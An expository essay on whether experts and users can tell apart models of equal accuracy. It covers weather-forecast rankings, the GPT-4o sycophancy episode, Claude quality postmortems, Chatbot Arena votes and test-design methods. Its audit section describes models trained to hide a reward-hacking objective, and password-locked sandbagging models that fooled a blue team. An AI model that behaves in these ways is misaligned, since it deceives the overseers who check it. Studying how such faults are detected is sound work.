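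In *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms* (2014), Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues asked users of a film-recommendation site to compare lists from three common collaborative-filtering algorithms, which predict what a person will like from the ratings of many users. Participants compared the lists on novelty, diversity, accuracy, satisfaction and degree of personalisation, and chose the algorithm they would prefer to use in future.

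Participants were more satisfied with lists they found diverse and less satisfied with lists they found novel, and their satisfaction predicted which algorithm they chose. Novelty may have lowered satisfaction because it is hard to judge a recommendation for a film one has never heard of.

The researchers chose the algorithms because they were common, not because they were equally accurate, so some of the preference may reflect better predictions. The participants were also not experts in the usual sense, although each was the best available judge of their own taste.

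In a follow-up study, *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2015) let people switch between algorithms while using the site. Most of those who used this option tried a few algorithms and then settled on one. The most popular was matrix factorisation, which describes users and films by a small set of hidden traits. Item-item filtering, which recommends films similar to those a user has rated highly, came a close second. Users chose both much more often than an algorithm that ranked films by average rating and so gave everyone the same recommendations.

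The algorithms' lists differed measurably, but these differences did not directly predict which algorithm a user chose. Users may not notice the properties that researchers can easily calculate from a list. For example, two lists might have very different diversity scores based on genre labels, yet seem equally varied to a user.

### Rain forecasts ranked by meteorologists

Professional meteorologists took part in a better-controlled experiment on nowcasting, or forecasting the weather up to two hours ahead. Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021), in *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar*, compared their model, DGMR, with two others. PySTEPS, a widely used system, estimates how rain is moving from recent radar maps and projects that movement forward. The axial attention model is a neural network that predicts the rain rate in each square of the map.

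The participants were 56 meteorologists at the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, whose jobs include interpreting forecasts and issuing warnings. Each ranked nowcasts for 20 events, ten with medium rain and ten with heavy rain, and no two people judged the same set. For each event, they saw the radar map at the start, the rain that fell 30, 60 and 90 minutes later, and the three models' nowcasts, unnamed and in random order. The researchers told them to base their preference on "accuracy and value".

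The meteorologists ranked DGMR first in 89% of the medium-rain cases and 90% of the heavy-rain cases. If they had been unable to tell the nowcasts apart, each model would have come first about a third of the time. All of the meteorologists also judged three difficult events picked by the Met Office's chief meteorologist, who was independent of the research team. DGMR received 93% of first places for showers over eastern Scotland but only 73% for an intense band of rain that weakened as it moved.

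Whether the models had matched accuracy depends on the score. The critical success index (CSI) measures how well a forecast locates rain above a chosen rate:

$$CSI = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

A hit is a square where both the forecast and the observed rain exceed that rate. The researchers also used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a forecast's probabilities with what happened. They also measured how much the rain varied from place to place at different scales.

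| Measure | Axial attention compared with DGMR | PySTEPS compared with DGMR |
|---|---|---|
| Location of rain (CSI) | Similar | Worse |
| Probabilities for single squares (CRPS) | Similar | Similar |
| Probabilities for larger areas (CRPS) | Worse | Similar for average rain, worse for maximum rain |
| Small-scale variation | Too little | Similar |

DGMR and the axial attention model have nearly matched accuracy on CSI, although the researchers set no tolerance for a match. The meteorologists ranked DGMR first in 89% of cases, so they preferred it to the axial attention model in at least 89% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar* (2021), the preprint of the same paper, notes that the neural networks had similar scores on the Scottish showers but that experts judged their forecasts to be significantly different.

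This is strong evidence that experts can perceive a difference that a standard accuracy score doesn't show. However, the difference also showed up in the measure of small-scale variation, so it could have been found without a meteorologist. Because no laypeople took part, we don't know how much the meteorologists' training helped. Anyone might notice that one map looks blocky, but judging whether a storm is developing too quickly presumably takes experience.

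The researchers interviewed ten of the meteorologists afterwards. The interviewees described the axial attention model's nowcasts as "too bland" and "blocky" but with "good spatial extent", and said PySTEPS put rain in the wrong places and made it too intense. Ravuri and colleagues conclude that participants judged the nowcasts on location, extent, motion and intensity rather than visual realism. The interviews show that participants could describe how the models differed, but they are weaker evidence about what caused the rankings, because people can give sensible reasons for a choice they made on first impressions.

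### Why a blurred forecast can score well

The axial attention model's maps looked bland because they were blurred. Its forecasts for 90 minutes ahead had only as much detail as a radar map with 16-kilometre squares, although the data had one-kilometre squares. A model can learn to blur its forecasts because hedging between possible outcomes improves many scores.

If $Y$ is the rain that will fall in a square and $f$ is the forecast, the expected squared error is

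$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - f)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (\mathbb{E}[Y] - f)^2$$

The first term does not depend on the forecast, and the second is smallest when $f$ equals the average of all possible outcomes. The forecast that scores best may therefore not be a possible outcome itself.

Suppose a shower will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two towns, each equally likely, and leave the other dry. A sharp forecast picks one town at random and predicts 10 mm there. A blurred forecast predicts 5 mm in both.

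| Forecast | Average squared error, both towns added | CSI for rain above 2 mm | CSI for rain above 8 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 100 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Blurred | 50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The sharp forecast looks like real weather, but when it places rain over the wrong town, the error counts as both a miss and a false alarm. The blurred forecast has half the squared error and a better CSI for light rain, but it never predicts heavy rain. Ravuri and colleagues report the same weakness in earlier neural networks, which predicted light rain accurately but did poorly on the heavier rain that matters most to forecasters.

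DGMR has two additional networks that discourage blurring during training. One learns to distinguish single forecast maps from real radar maps, the other does the same with sequences of maps, and DGMR learns to produce forecasts that neither can distinguish from real radar. Training also penalises errors in each square. A version trained with only this penalty had the best CSI of all the versions the researchers tried, but its probabilities were much worse and its rain lacked realistic variation. A developer who selected models by CSI alone would have picked this version, which lacked the features that the meteorologists valued.

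### Evaluations of newer weather models

*Nowcast3D for effective precipitation nowcasting* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar blind test with 160 meteorologists from 30 Chinese provinces and municipalities. In assessments made after the event, participants preferred the new Nowcast3D model 57% of the time, compared with 27% for its closest rival. Nowcast3D also outperformed its rivals on the standard scores, so the test does not show whether people could distinguish equally accurate models.

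Preferences were less clear for global models, which forecast the weather days ahead. In *Assessing the Skill and Sensitivity of AI-Generated Global NWP Emulators* (Harrison, Supinie and colleagues, 2025), participants in an American forecasting experiment rated forecasts about seven days ahead from five machine-learning models, with the names hidden. The participants also rated the conventional models of the American weather service and of ECMWF, the European forecasting centre. Among the forecasts that started from European data, ECMWF's machine-learning model, AIFS, received the highest ratings, but participants rated most of the others much like ECMWF's conventional model. The exception was Aurora, whose maps they found much smoother, with weaker winds.

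Participants also compared two sets of forecasts from the machine-learning model GraphCast, one started from European data and the other from American data. They judged the European set to be better at placing large weather systems. The American set tended to have weaker jet streams. Forecasts from the same model can therefore look different because of their starting data, and an expert who did not know this might attribute the difference to the model.

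A computer may find differences between these models' forecasts and real weather that people overlook or don't mind. *Every Fixed Metric Has a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a neural network trained to distinguish forecasts from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. It rated forecasts from GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, both used in the American experiment, as less realistic the further ahead they were, up to eight days, while its ratings of conventional forecasts stayed about the same. But participants in that experiment rated most of the machine-learning models about as highly as ECMWF's conventional one. They were judging quality rather than realism, so they may have noticed the difference and considered it unimportant.

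Forecasters at Germany's national weather service had much longer to get to know a model. *AICON* (2026) describes a machine-learning model that the service brought into full operation in March 2026, alongside its conventional model, ICON. The forecasters compared AICON with other models almost daily and found its forecasts for Central Europe very similar in quality to ICON's. But they noticed that its maps were smoother and it tended to underestimate extremes such as strong winds.

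Measurements supported both observations. AICON's winds varied about as much as ICON's at scales above 250 kilometres but less at smaller scales. Both models' forecasts of Typhoon Sinlaku in April 2026 were too weak, AICON's more so than ICON's. This may be the closest example from everyday work of experts describing how two similarly accurate models differ. However, the evaluation was not blind, and forecasters who knew that AICON was a neural network might have been looking for smooth maps. The service also did not quantify their judgements.

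AICON's successive forecasts for the same day were also significantly more consistent than ICON's. Each new forecast may revise the previous one, sometimes moving further from what eventually happens. A forecaster who used both models every day might notice this difference in consistency, but could not see it by comparing only the latest maps.

*Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) reports a median rating of 8 out of 10 for a new model, StormScope, over 111 evaluations in a five-week American experiment. Forecasters clearly preferred it to WoFSCast, a neural network that imitates a conventional storm-forecasting system. The researchers used WoFSCast as a stand-in because they had no direct comparison with the conventional system.

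Forecasters in the American and German evaluations of global models noticed the same smooth maps and weak extremes that the Met Office's meteorologists had seen in 2021. The Met Office's meteorologists overwhelmingly preferred the model without these faults, but the German forecasters found AICON useful despite them. The difference may be due to the task, because fine detail matters more when warning of a downpour in the next hour than when predicting the position of a low-pressure system next week.

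### Whether the preferred forecast leads to better decisions

A consistent preference in a blind test shows that people perceived a difference, but the forecast they prefer could still lead to worse decisions. Suppose that in the two-town example, protecting a town from flooding costs £10,000 and a flood in an unprotected town costs £100,000. An official who trusts the sharp forecast protects only one town, which costs £60,000 on average (£10,000 plus a 50% chance of losing £100,000). The blurred forecast looks less like real rain, but it shows that either town could flood, so an official who uses it protects both towns for £20,000.

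A model that makes realistic maps can convey this too if it produces many of them, with the shower over one town in some and over the other in the rest. Ravuri and colleagues tested DGMR in this way by calculating relative economic value, which in its standard form is

$$V = \frac{E_{climate} - E_{forecast}}{E_{climate} - E_{perfect}}$$

Here $E_{forecast}$ is the average expense of someone who acts on the forecast, $E_{climate}$ is that of someone who knows only how often heavy rain occurs, and $E_{perfect}$ is that of someone with perfect forecasts. DGMR had the highest value of the models compared.

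The researchers present the meteorologists' preference as support for this result. But the economic analysis used 20 DGMR forecasts for each event, while the meteorologists ranked single forecasts. The meteorologists had also seen what happened, which is impossible when deciding whether to issue a warning. DGMR was the better model in both evaluations, but the experiment did not measure whether meteorologists make better decisions with it.

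Even the ranking of models by economic value may not hold for every user. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared a machine-learning model with a conventional one on several weather-dependent decisions. Some differences appeared only when they evaluated decisions rather than forecasts, and the better model could change even between seemingly similar tasks. The model a meteorologist prefers overall could therefore be the better choice for flood warnings but not for managing a wind farm.

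Experts' preferences still matter in practice, because forecasters may ignore a model whose output they find implausible. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), written by the model's developers, states that forecasters value physically plausible output and recognisable weather patterns, and that good overall scores are not enough to earn their trust. A slightly less accurate model could therefore lead to better warnings if forecasters use it but disregard the more accurate one.

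## Noticing changes in language models

People can judge even more in a language model's replies than in a weather map. Developers usually compare models by benchmark scores, the share of correct answers to a fixed set of questions, and treat two models as similar if their scores are about equal. Suppose two chatbots each answer 900 of 1,000 medical questions correctly. One might open every reply with a compliment, write three times as much as the other, or abandon a correct answer as soon as the user objects. A program that checks only the final answers would give both the same score.

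Models with equal scores can also differ in rare faults. If a fault ruined 0.8% of a chatbot's replies at random, a score of 90% would fall to about 89.3%. The margin of error on a test of 1,000 questions is nearly two points either way, so the developer could easily attribute the drop to chance. Users together see far more replies than any benchmark contains, and AI companies have described several occasions when people noticed something the companies' own tests had missed.

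### A model that flattered its users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

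The company had checked the update in several ways before release. One was an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

| Check | What it covered | Result before release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
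| Expert testing | Impressions of staff who spent a lot of time with the model | Some said that it "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but these mostly focused on malicious users, and none of the checks required for release measured sycophancy. Managers had to decide whether to hold back the update over a few testers' impressions when everything else looked positive. They released it, which the company now says was the wrong decision.

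The testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave. They noticed a difference but did not identify it; nobody explicitly reported sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, this is hard because odd models are common during development, it is difficult to work out what is wrong with one, and testers can end up doubting their own judgement. Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, so other evidence could easily outweigh a vague feeling.

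The users in the A/B test may also have noticed the difference and liked it. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that these ratings can favour agreeable replies. The A/B test used the same kind of rating to judge the result, so it was poorly suited to showing that the model had become too agreeable. Compliments are also pleasant in a single reply and may become irritating only with repetition.

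After the release, OpenAI needed only a weekend of monitoring and user feedback to see that something was wrong. The large number of users must have helped. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users and accepted that no single default can suit all of them.

The testers' unease about this GPT-4o update is suggestive evidence that experienced people can sense a change that benchmarks do not measure. But the testers knew they were using a new version, and OpenAI has not published the scores that would show how closely the old and new versions matched. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers felt uneasy about most of them, their unease about this one would be weak evidence.

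### Degraded replies from Claude

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that replies from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had become worse. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run its models.

The first was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. The second fault began on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious mistakes into code. The third appeared at about the same time and sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word.

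Some of these faults were easier to notice than others. A Thai word in the middle of an English reply is obvious even to someone who has never used the chatbot, but a discarded word may only make a sentence slightly worse. The same request could also succeed once and fail the next time, so a user who tried to confirm her suspicion might have found nothing wrong.

The routing error also affected users unevenly, because once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too. Some users had a run of bad replies while others had none, so their reports contradicted one another. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

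Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a reply can contain one and still reach the right answer. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported, which made the problems harder to investigate. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the engineers did not immediately connect the rise with a routine change they had made that day.

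Users were right that quality had fallen, but few could have worked out why, because one symptom could have several causes and most people saw only their own conversations. Their descriptions still helped Anthropic, which found the third fault in a small model, Haiku 3.5, then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same fault and reversed the change there too.

The complaints from early August are harder to interpret. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and at that time the only known fault affected less than 1% of requests to one model. Some of the people complaining had probably encountered it, but others may have had replies no worse than usual.

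### Complaints about Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode followed in spring 2026. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 14 April that some of Anthropic's most prolific users thought Claude had got worse. Later that month, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

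| Change | In effect | What Anthropic's checks indicated before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code reasoned less by default before answering | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly less intelligent, but much faster on most tasks |
| A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | No fault found by code reviews, automated tests or staff use |
| An instruction told the model to keep its replies short | 16 to 20 April | No decline after several weeks of testing |

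Anthropic knew the first change had a downside and told users about it in a message inside the product. People who then said Claude Code felt less intelligent may have been right, but the message had given them a reason to expect it. Most users kept the new setting after Anthropic made it easier to change, which suggests they did not notice a decline or did not mind it.

The second change is better evidence that users can detect a fault, because nobody had told them about it. They described forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, as would be expected from a program that kept losing its record of why it had done things. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard for Anthropic's engineers to reproduce. The company's staff were also partly using a different version from the public one. Anthropic says that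 specific, reproducible examples from users allowed it to identify and fix the problems.

The first evaluations of the third change showed no decline in performance. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the model's instructions one at a time. One evaluation showed that the request for short replies had lowered performance by 3% in both of the models they tested. As with the copies of BERT, the difference appeared only in some tests.

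OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these accounts because something had gone wrong. The accounts describe complaints that turned out to be justified, so they can't show how often people complain about a model that has not changed.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested whether people's opinion of a language model can fall while the model stays the same. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a request and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie, or says both are bad before learning which models wrote them.

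The researchers kept only models that could not change, either because the company sold them as fixed, dated versions or because anyone could download the finished model. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models between May 2023 and August 2024. They then estimated

$$BothBad_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta \cdot Months_t + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

where $BothBad_{ipt}$ is 1 if vote $i$ on pair $p$ at time $t$ rejected both answers, and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_p$ absorbs how good the two models in the pair are, so $\beta$ measures how verdicts on the same two models changed from month to month.

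Voters became steadily harsher. The share of votes that rejected both answers averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all 14 pairs that received at least 50 votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model of a vote. If a visitor perceives the two answers as having quality $q_a$ and $q_b$, and accepts nothing below a threshold $r$, then

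$$BothBad = \mathbf{1}\{\max(q_a, q_b) < r\}$$

Suppose the answers are worth 6 and 5 out of 10. A visitor with a threshold of 4 votes for the first, while a visitor with a threshold of 7 rejects both, although the two visitors agree about which answer is better. The data fit this pattern. When voters did choose an answer in 2024, they picked the model with the higher overall rating about as often at the end of the period as at the start. (That share had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes.)

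Harder requests, a different mix of voters or hidden changes to the models could have produced the same trend, so the researchers repeated the calculation on parts of the data.

| Votes included | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Easy requests in English, with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Dated models from OpenAI and Anthropic only | 1.41 |
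| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by date of arrival | 1.25 |

The trend appears in every row, including the one that compares the same voters over time. People who started voting later were also harsher from their first vote, probably because they had already used better AI elsewhere.

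The public records used in the study contain no requests or answers, so requests may have become harder in ways the researchers could not measure. Each "voter" is a network address, which several people may share. The researchers also can't tell from the votes whether people raised their standards or started to examine answers more closely. Only closer examination would mean that people were getting better at noticing flaws.

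Rising standards could explain some of the background complaints that Anthropic found hard to interpret in August 2025. They are a poor explanation for the sharp increase in complaints on 29 August, because the trend on Chatbot Arena took months to develop.

Chen and colleagues also found a way to separate the two explanations. For each of 18 models that many people had judged, they estimated the monthly trend from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own verdicts. Before this correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to get significantly worse. After it, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, and only three models still had a significant rise. A company could run a similar check by continuing to collect blind votes on an old, unchanged model. If complaints about the new model increased but verdicts on the old one did not get worse, the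 new model would probably be the cause.

### What a blind vote can show

Blind votes prevent people from judging a model by its name, but they measure preference, which is only indirect evidence about whether people can tell two models apart. Chatbot Arena converts votes into ratings. If one model is rated $\Delta$ points above another, its expected share of the votes, counting a tie as half a win, is

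$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

Two models with equal ratings should each get half the votes when compared directly. This could happen because voters see no difference between them, or because one model gives shorter answers, which half of the voters always prefer, while the other half always prefer the longer ones. In the second case, every voter can tell the models apart even though the ratings are equal.

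A vote also doesn't record why the voter preferred an answer. They may choose it because it is correct, or because it is longer, better laid out or more flattering, and OpenAI's experience suggests that flattery can win approval. Specialists might be less easily swayed on their own subject, but *Whose Gold?* found identical expert and crowd rankings, which suggests that specialists won't necessarily rank models differently from the crowd.

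### Ratings of reasoning texts

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people more text to compare. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) asked 15 computer science or healthcare researchers to rate such texts. The texts were written for problems from MedCalc-Bench, in which a model calculates a clinical value from a patient's note. Each participant saw five examples and rated from 1 to 5 how clear the steps were, how easily the answer followed from them, and how confident they felt that they had understood. They also ranked the texts from most to least understandable.

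The texts came from only four sources. Two were single models, GPT-OSS-20B and DAPO-Qwen-32B. The other two were combinations of models. For each short piece of the reasoning, two models each proposed a version, and a third selected the version it predicted best.

The two single models had similar accuracy with their own reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% of 100 problems right and DAPO-Qwen-32B got 41%. The 15 participants still found a consistent difference between them. They rated the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B as significantly less clear (p < 0.0001), and it also scored lower on ease of following and confidence.

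The match is loose, though, because each score has a margin of error of about ten points. The p-values may also be too low, since each person rated several texts. Participants weren't asked whether the texts came from different models, so the results are evidence of a visible difference but don't test whether people could identify it. Participants also often lacked the medical knowledge the problems required, so they were mostly judging how the texts read.

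Pal and colleagues also measured how consistently a text led other models to the same answer. People tended to give better ratings to texts that did this more consistently. But with four sources, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, and the researchers advise caution. A text can also consistently lead other models to a wrong answer. A model chosen for its clear reasoning might be easier to follow, but it would not necessarily be right more often, nor would its text necessarily reflect how it reached its answer. Belief bias could make this worse if the clearer text also fitted what the reader already thought.

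### Audits by expert teams

An auditor may spend days looking for a fault in a model, much longer than the few minutes a rater spends on a text. To test auditors, researchers have trained a model to behave badly in some way and asked the auditors to find out what was done, without telling them beforehand.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise of this kind, published by Marks and colleagues in 2025, in which four teams examined a model with a hidden objective. The objective related to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training is scored instead of doing the task properly. The model's trainers had also taught it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams discovered it. This was demanding because the teams had to work out what the model was doing, not just call it suspicious. The exercise included no harmless model as a control,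 so it provides no evidence about false alarms.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, three of them benign and two that sandbagged. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one is able to, which could hide a model's dangerous ability from the people checking it. The two sandbagging models did badly on certain tests unless the request contained a password, which raised their scores by at least ten percentage points. The red team could also give any of the five models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, as long as these did not affect its accuracy.

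A second team of three or four people, the blue team, had to decide which models were sandbagging. It could compare them with a weaker model that it knew to be harmless. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models further.

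The blue team judged only one of the five models correctly in the first phase. It missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three benign ones. With further training allowed, it got two right. Neither result suggests that the experts did better than guessing. The first doesn't show that they did worse, since someone who tossed a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time.

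The team noticed that the benign models behaved strangely, but mistook their harmless habits for evidence of sandbagging. The sandbagging models looked ordinary because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model's answers. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but the odd habits also triggered them, so the team did not know when to trust the probes.

Reading answers and trying prompts had mostly worked in an earlier trial with simpler models, although the team missed one sandbagging model. The difference between the two games suggests that experts can find a hidden fault when nobody has tried hard to disguise it. Taylor and colleagues point out that faults that arise by accident may be easier to find than ones a red team has planted.

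Further training was the most useful method. When the blue team trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, the model regained its full ability. But the scores of benign models sometimes rose as well, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. The exercise involved one blue team and only a handful of models, so it can't provide general rates of success or false alarms.

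### Automatic descriptions of a model's behaviour

Human audits are slow, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model as the auditor. They made 56 altered copies of the model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, by combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it. Some behaviours were obvious, such as always flattering the user. Others appeared only in particular situations, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

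The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then wrote ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, another model wrote many openings, and the altered model continued them as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the altered model. It averaged 51.3% for the training method that made the behaviour easiest to identify and 22.2% for the one that made it hardest.

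The auditor reliably identified behaviours that appeared in ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion. It had more trouble interpreting subtler evidence. One altered model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the auditor mistook this for sycophancy even though it had access to summaries that described the pattern correctly. OpenAI's testers had made roughly the opposite mistake when they attributed a sycophantic model's behaviour to tone and style.

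Some tools lowered the auditor's success rate. One altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but its output then often described faults it did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads. The success rate with this tool fell to 22.3%.

All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, with no unaltered model as a control, so the study did not measure the auditor's false-alarm rate. The auditor was also allowed ten guesses per attempt, which is generous. A hospital that received a list of ten possible faults, at most one of them real, would have to investigate them all.

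Other automatic methods compare two versions of a model directly. Minder and colleagues (2025), cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, had a language model examine differences in a model's internal activity before and after extra training and infer what the training had been about. The language model was significantly more accurate than programs that could only question the trained model. Such a method could help an expert decide where to look, but it requires access to the internal activity of both versions, which users of commercial chatbots do not have.

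In *AuditBench*, another language model checked the auditor's guesses against the behaviours the researchers had planted. This works as long as someone knows the right answer. An ordinary update has no planted behaviours, so people would have to check a description such as "the new version agrees with users more often" by comparing replies from the two versions without knowing which version wrote each one.

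## How to test whether experts can tell two models apart

A hospital could test whether its radiologists can tell two equally accurate X-ray models apart by showing them unnamed outputs from both and asking which model produced each one. The results would mean little if one model were more accurate, if the screen layout revealed which model was which, or if too few radiologists took part, so the researchers need to address these problems before showing anyone the outputs.

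### Matching the models

The first step is to choose a tolerance for matched accuracy, such as two percentage points, and show that the gap between the models is smaller than that. Suppose again that each model is right on 950 of 1,000 test X-rays and that they disagree on 40. The observed gap is zero, but another 1,000 X-rays might produce a different result. When two models have equal scores on the same $n$ cases and disagree on a share $d$ of them, the standard error of the gap is

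$$SE = \sqrt{d/n}$$

The standard error of the difference between the two models' scores is 0.63 points here, so a 90% confidence interval extends about one point either side of the observed difference. The interval is within the tolerance, so the researchers can treat the models as matched on this test set.

They should then repeat the check on subgroups of patients and on shifted data, such as X-rays from another hospital. Otherwise, radiologists might tell the models apart only because one is less accurate for older patients. The check is harder with small groups. For 100 patients over 80, with the same disagreement rate, the interval would extend 3.3 points either way, and the researchers would need about 270 such patients to confirm a match within two points.

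### Choosing the cases

Next, the researchers measure the disagreement rate, which can't be more than twice the error rate and determines how much the radiologists could learn from the labels alone. If the models disagree on 4% of X-rays, a radiologist who sees only labels has to guess on the other 96%. Even if they always identified the right model when the labels differed, they would be right only 52% of the time on average for randomly chosen cases (0.96 × 50% + 0.04 × 100%). The researchers would need about 4,900 answers to distinguish that reliably from guessing.

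Using only cases where the models' labels disagree raises the highest possible score to 100%, but it tests whether radiologists can notice a difference when someone has already found the relevant X-rays. Random cases test whether they would notice one in ordinary work, and may contain enough information if the radiologists also see probabilities or saliency maps, which can differ even when the labels agree.

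Whichever type they choose, researchers should set the selection rule in advance and pick at random from the cases that meet it. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes a test in which participants pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. All three make the same decisions on the five images shown, so participants can judge them only by their explanations. However, the researchers chose images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations. Success on this test would show that people can use helpful explanations, but not how often explanations are helpful.

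### Asking the question

The researchers then remove the models' names, use the same layout, colours and explanation method for both, and choose at random which model appears on the left.

*Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) proposes a series of experiments on the usefulness of explanations. In one task, participants study outputs labelled with the model that produced them, then match new outputs to the models. This is more suitable than asking which model is better, a question with no correct answer if the models match on every relevant measure. For the X-ray models, a radiologist might study 30 labelled examples from each, then see both models' outputs for a new X-ray and say which came from model A, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

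If radiologists see two outputs and say whether they came from the same model or different ones, some will say "different" whenever they are unsure. Christensen (2023) calls this response bias in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, which covers tests such as those food companies use to find out whether people can taste a change in a recipe. A forced choice between two outputs largely removes the bias, because both answers are always on the screen.

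The food industry also uses the duo-trio test, which needs no labelled examples. Participants examine a reference item and then say which of two others matches it. This would suit radiologists who have never seen either model, but it is much less sensitive. By Christensen's formulas, a difference that people detect 76% of the time when they know what to look for would produce only 58% correct answers in a duo-trio test. Researchers would need nearly 290 answers to detect it reliably, compared with about 27 if participants knew what to look for. Telling them makes the test more sensitive, but it also spares them the hardest part of the task, which is finding the difference. Labelled examples are a compromise because participants can use them to work out the difference themselves.

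After the forced choices, the researchers ask each radiologist to describe how the models differ. If the researchers planted the difference, they can have two people score the descriptions independently, without knowing which models each radiologist saw. If nobody knows the true difference, the researchers can give the description to a second radiologist who has seen no labelled examples and ask her to use it to sort new outputs by model. If she does better than chance, the description contains information about the models.

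### Controls

Some trials should use the same model on both sides. If the question is "same or different?", these trials show how often people report a difference that doesn't exist. A radiologist who answers "different" for 80% of the pairs that use two models has detected something if she gives that answer for 30% of same-model pairs, but not if she gives it for 80% of those too. The two sides must show different X-rays, because many models always give the same output for the same X-ray, which would make same-model pairs obvious.

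As a control for the forced-choice test, the researchers can randomly divide one model's outputs into two sets, labelled A and B, and run the whole procedure on them. Participants should score about 50%. A clearly higher score would mean that something other than the model, such as the order of the files, is revealing the answer. Participants' descriptions of the two sets would also show how readily people invent a difference. Many participants in Popowski and colleagues' study reported patterns that weren't there.

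Another control uses two copies of one model that differ only in their training seed. Suppose radiologists tell model A from model B 70% of the time, but also tell two copies of model A apart 68% of the time. They can detect differences, but this doesn't show that they have recognised something characteristic of each model's design. Watson and colleagues' classifier could distinguish copies of an X-ray network by their explanations, so this could happen. Researchers who can train the models themselves can use some copies of each for the labelled examples and others for the test, so that only features the copies share will help the radiologists. A hospital that buys finished models usually can't do this.

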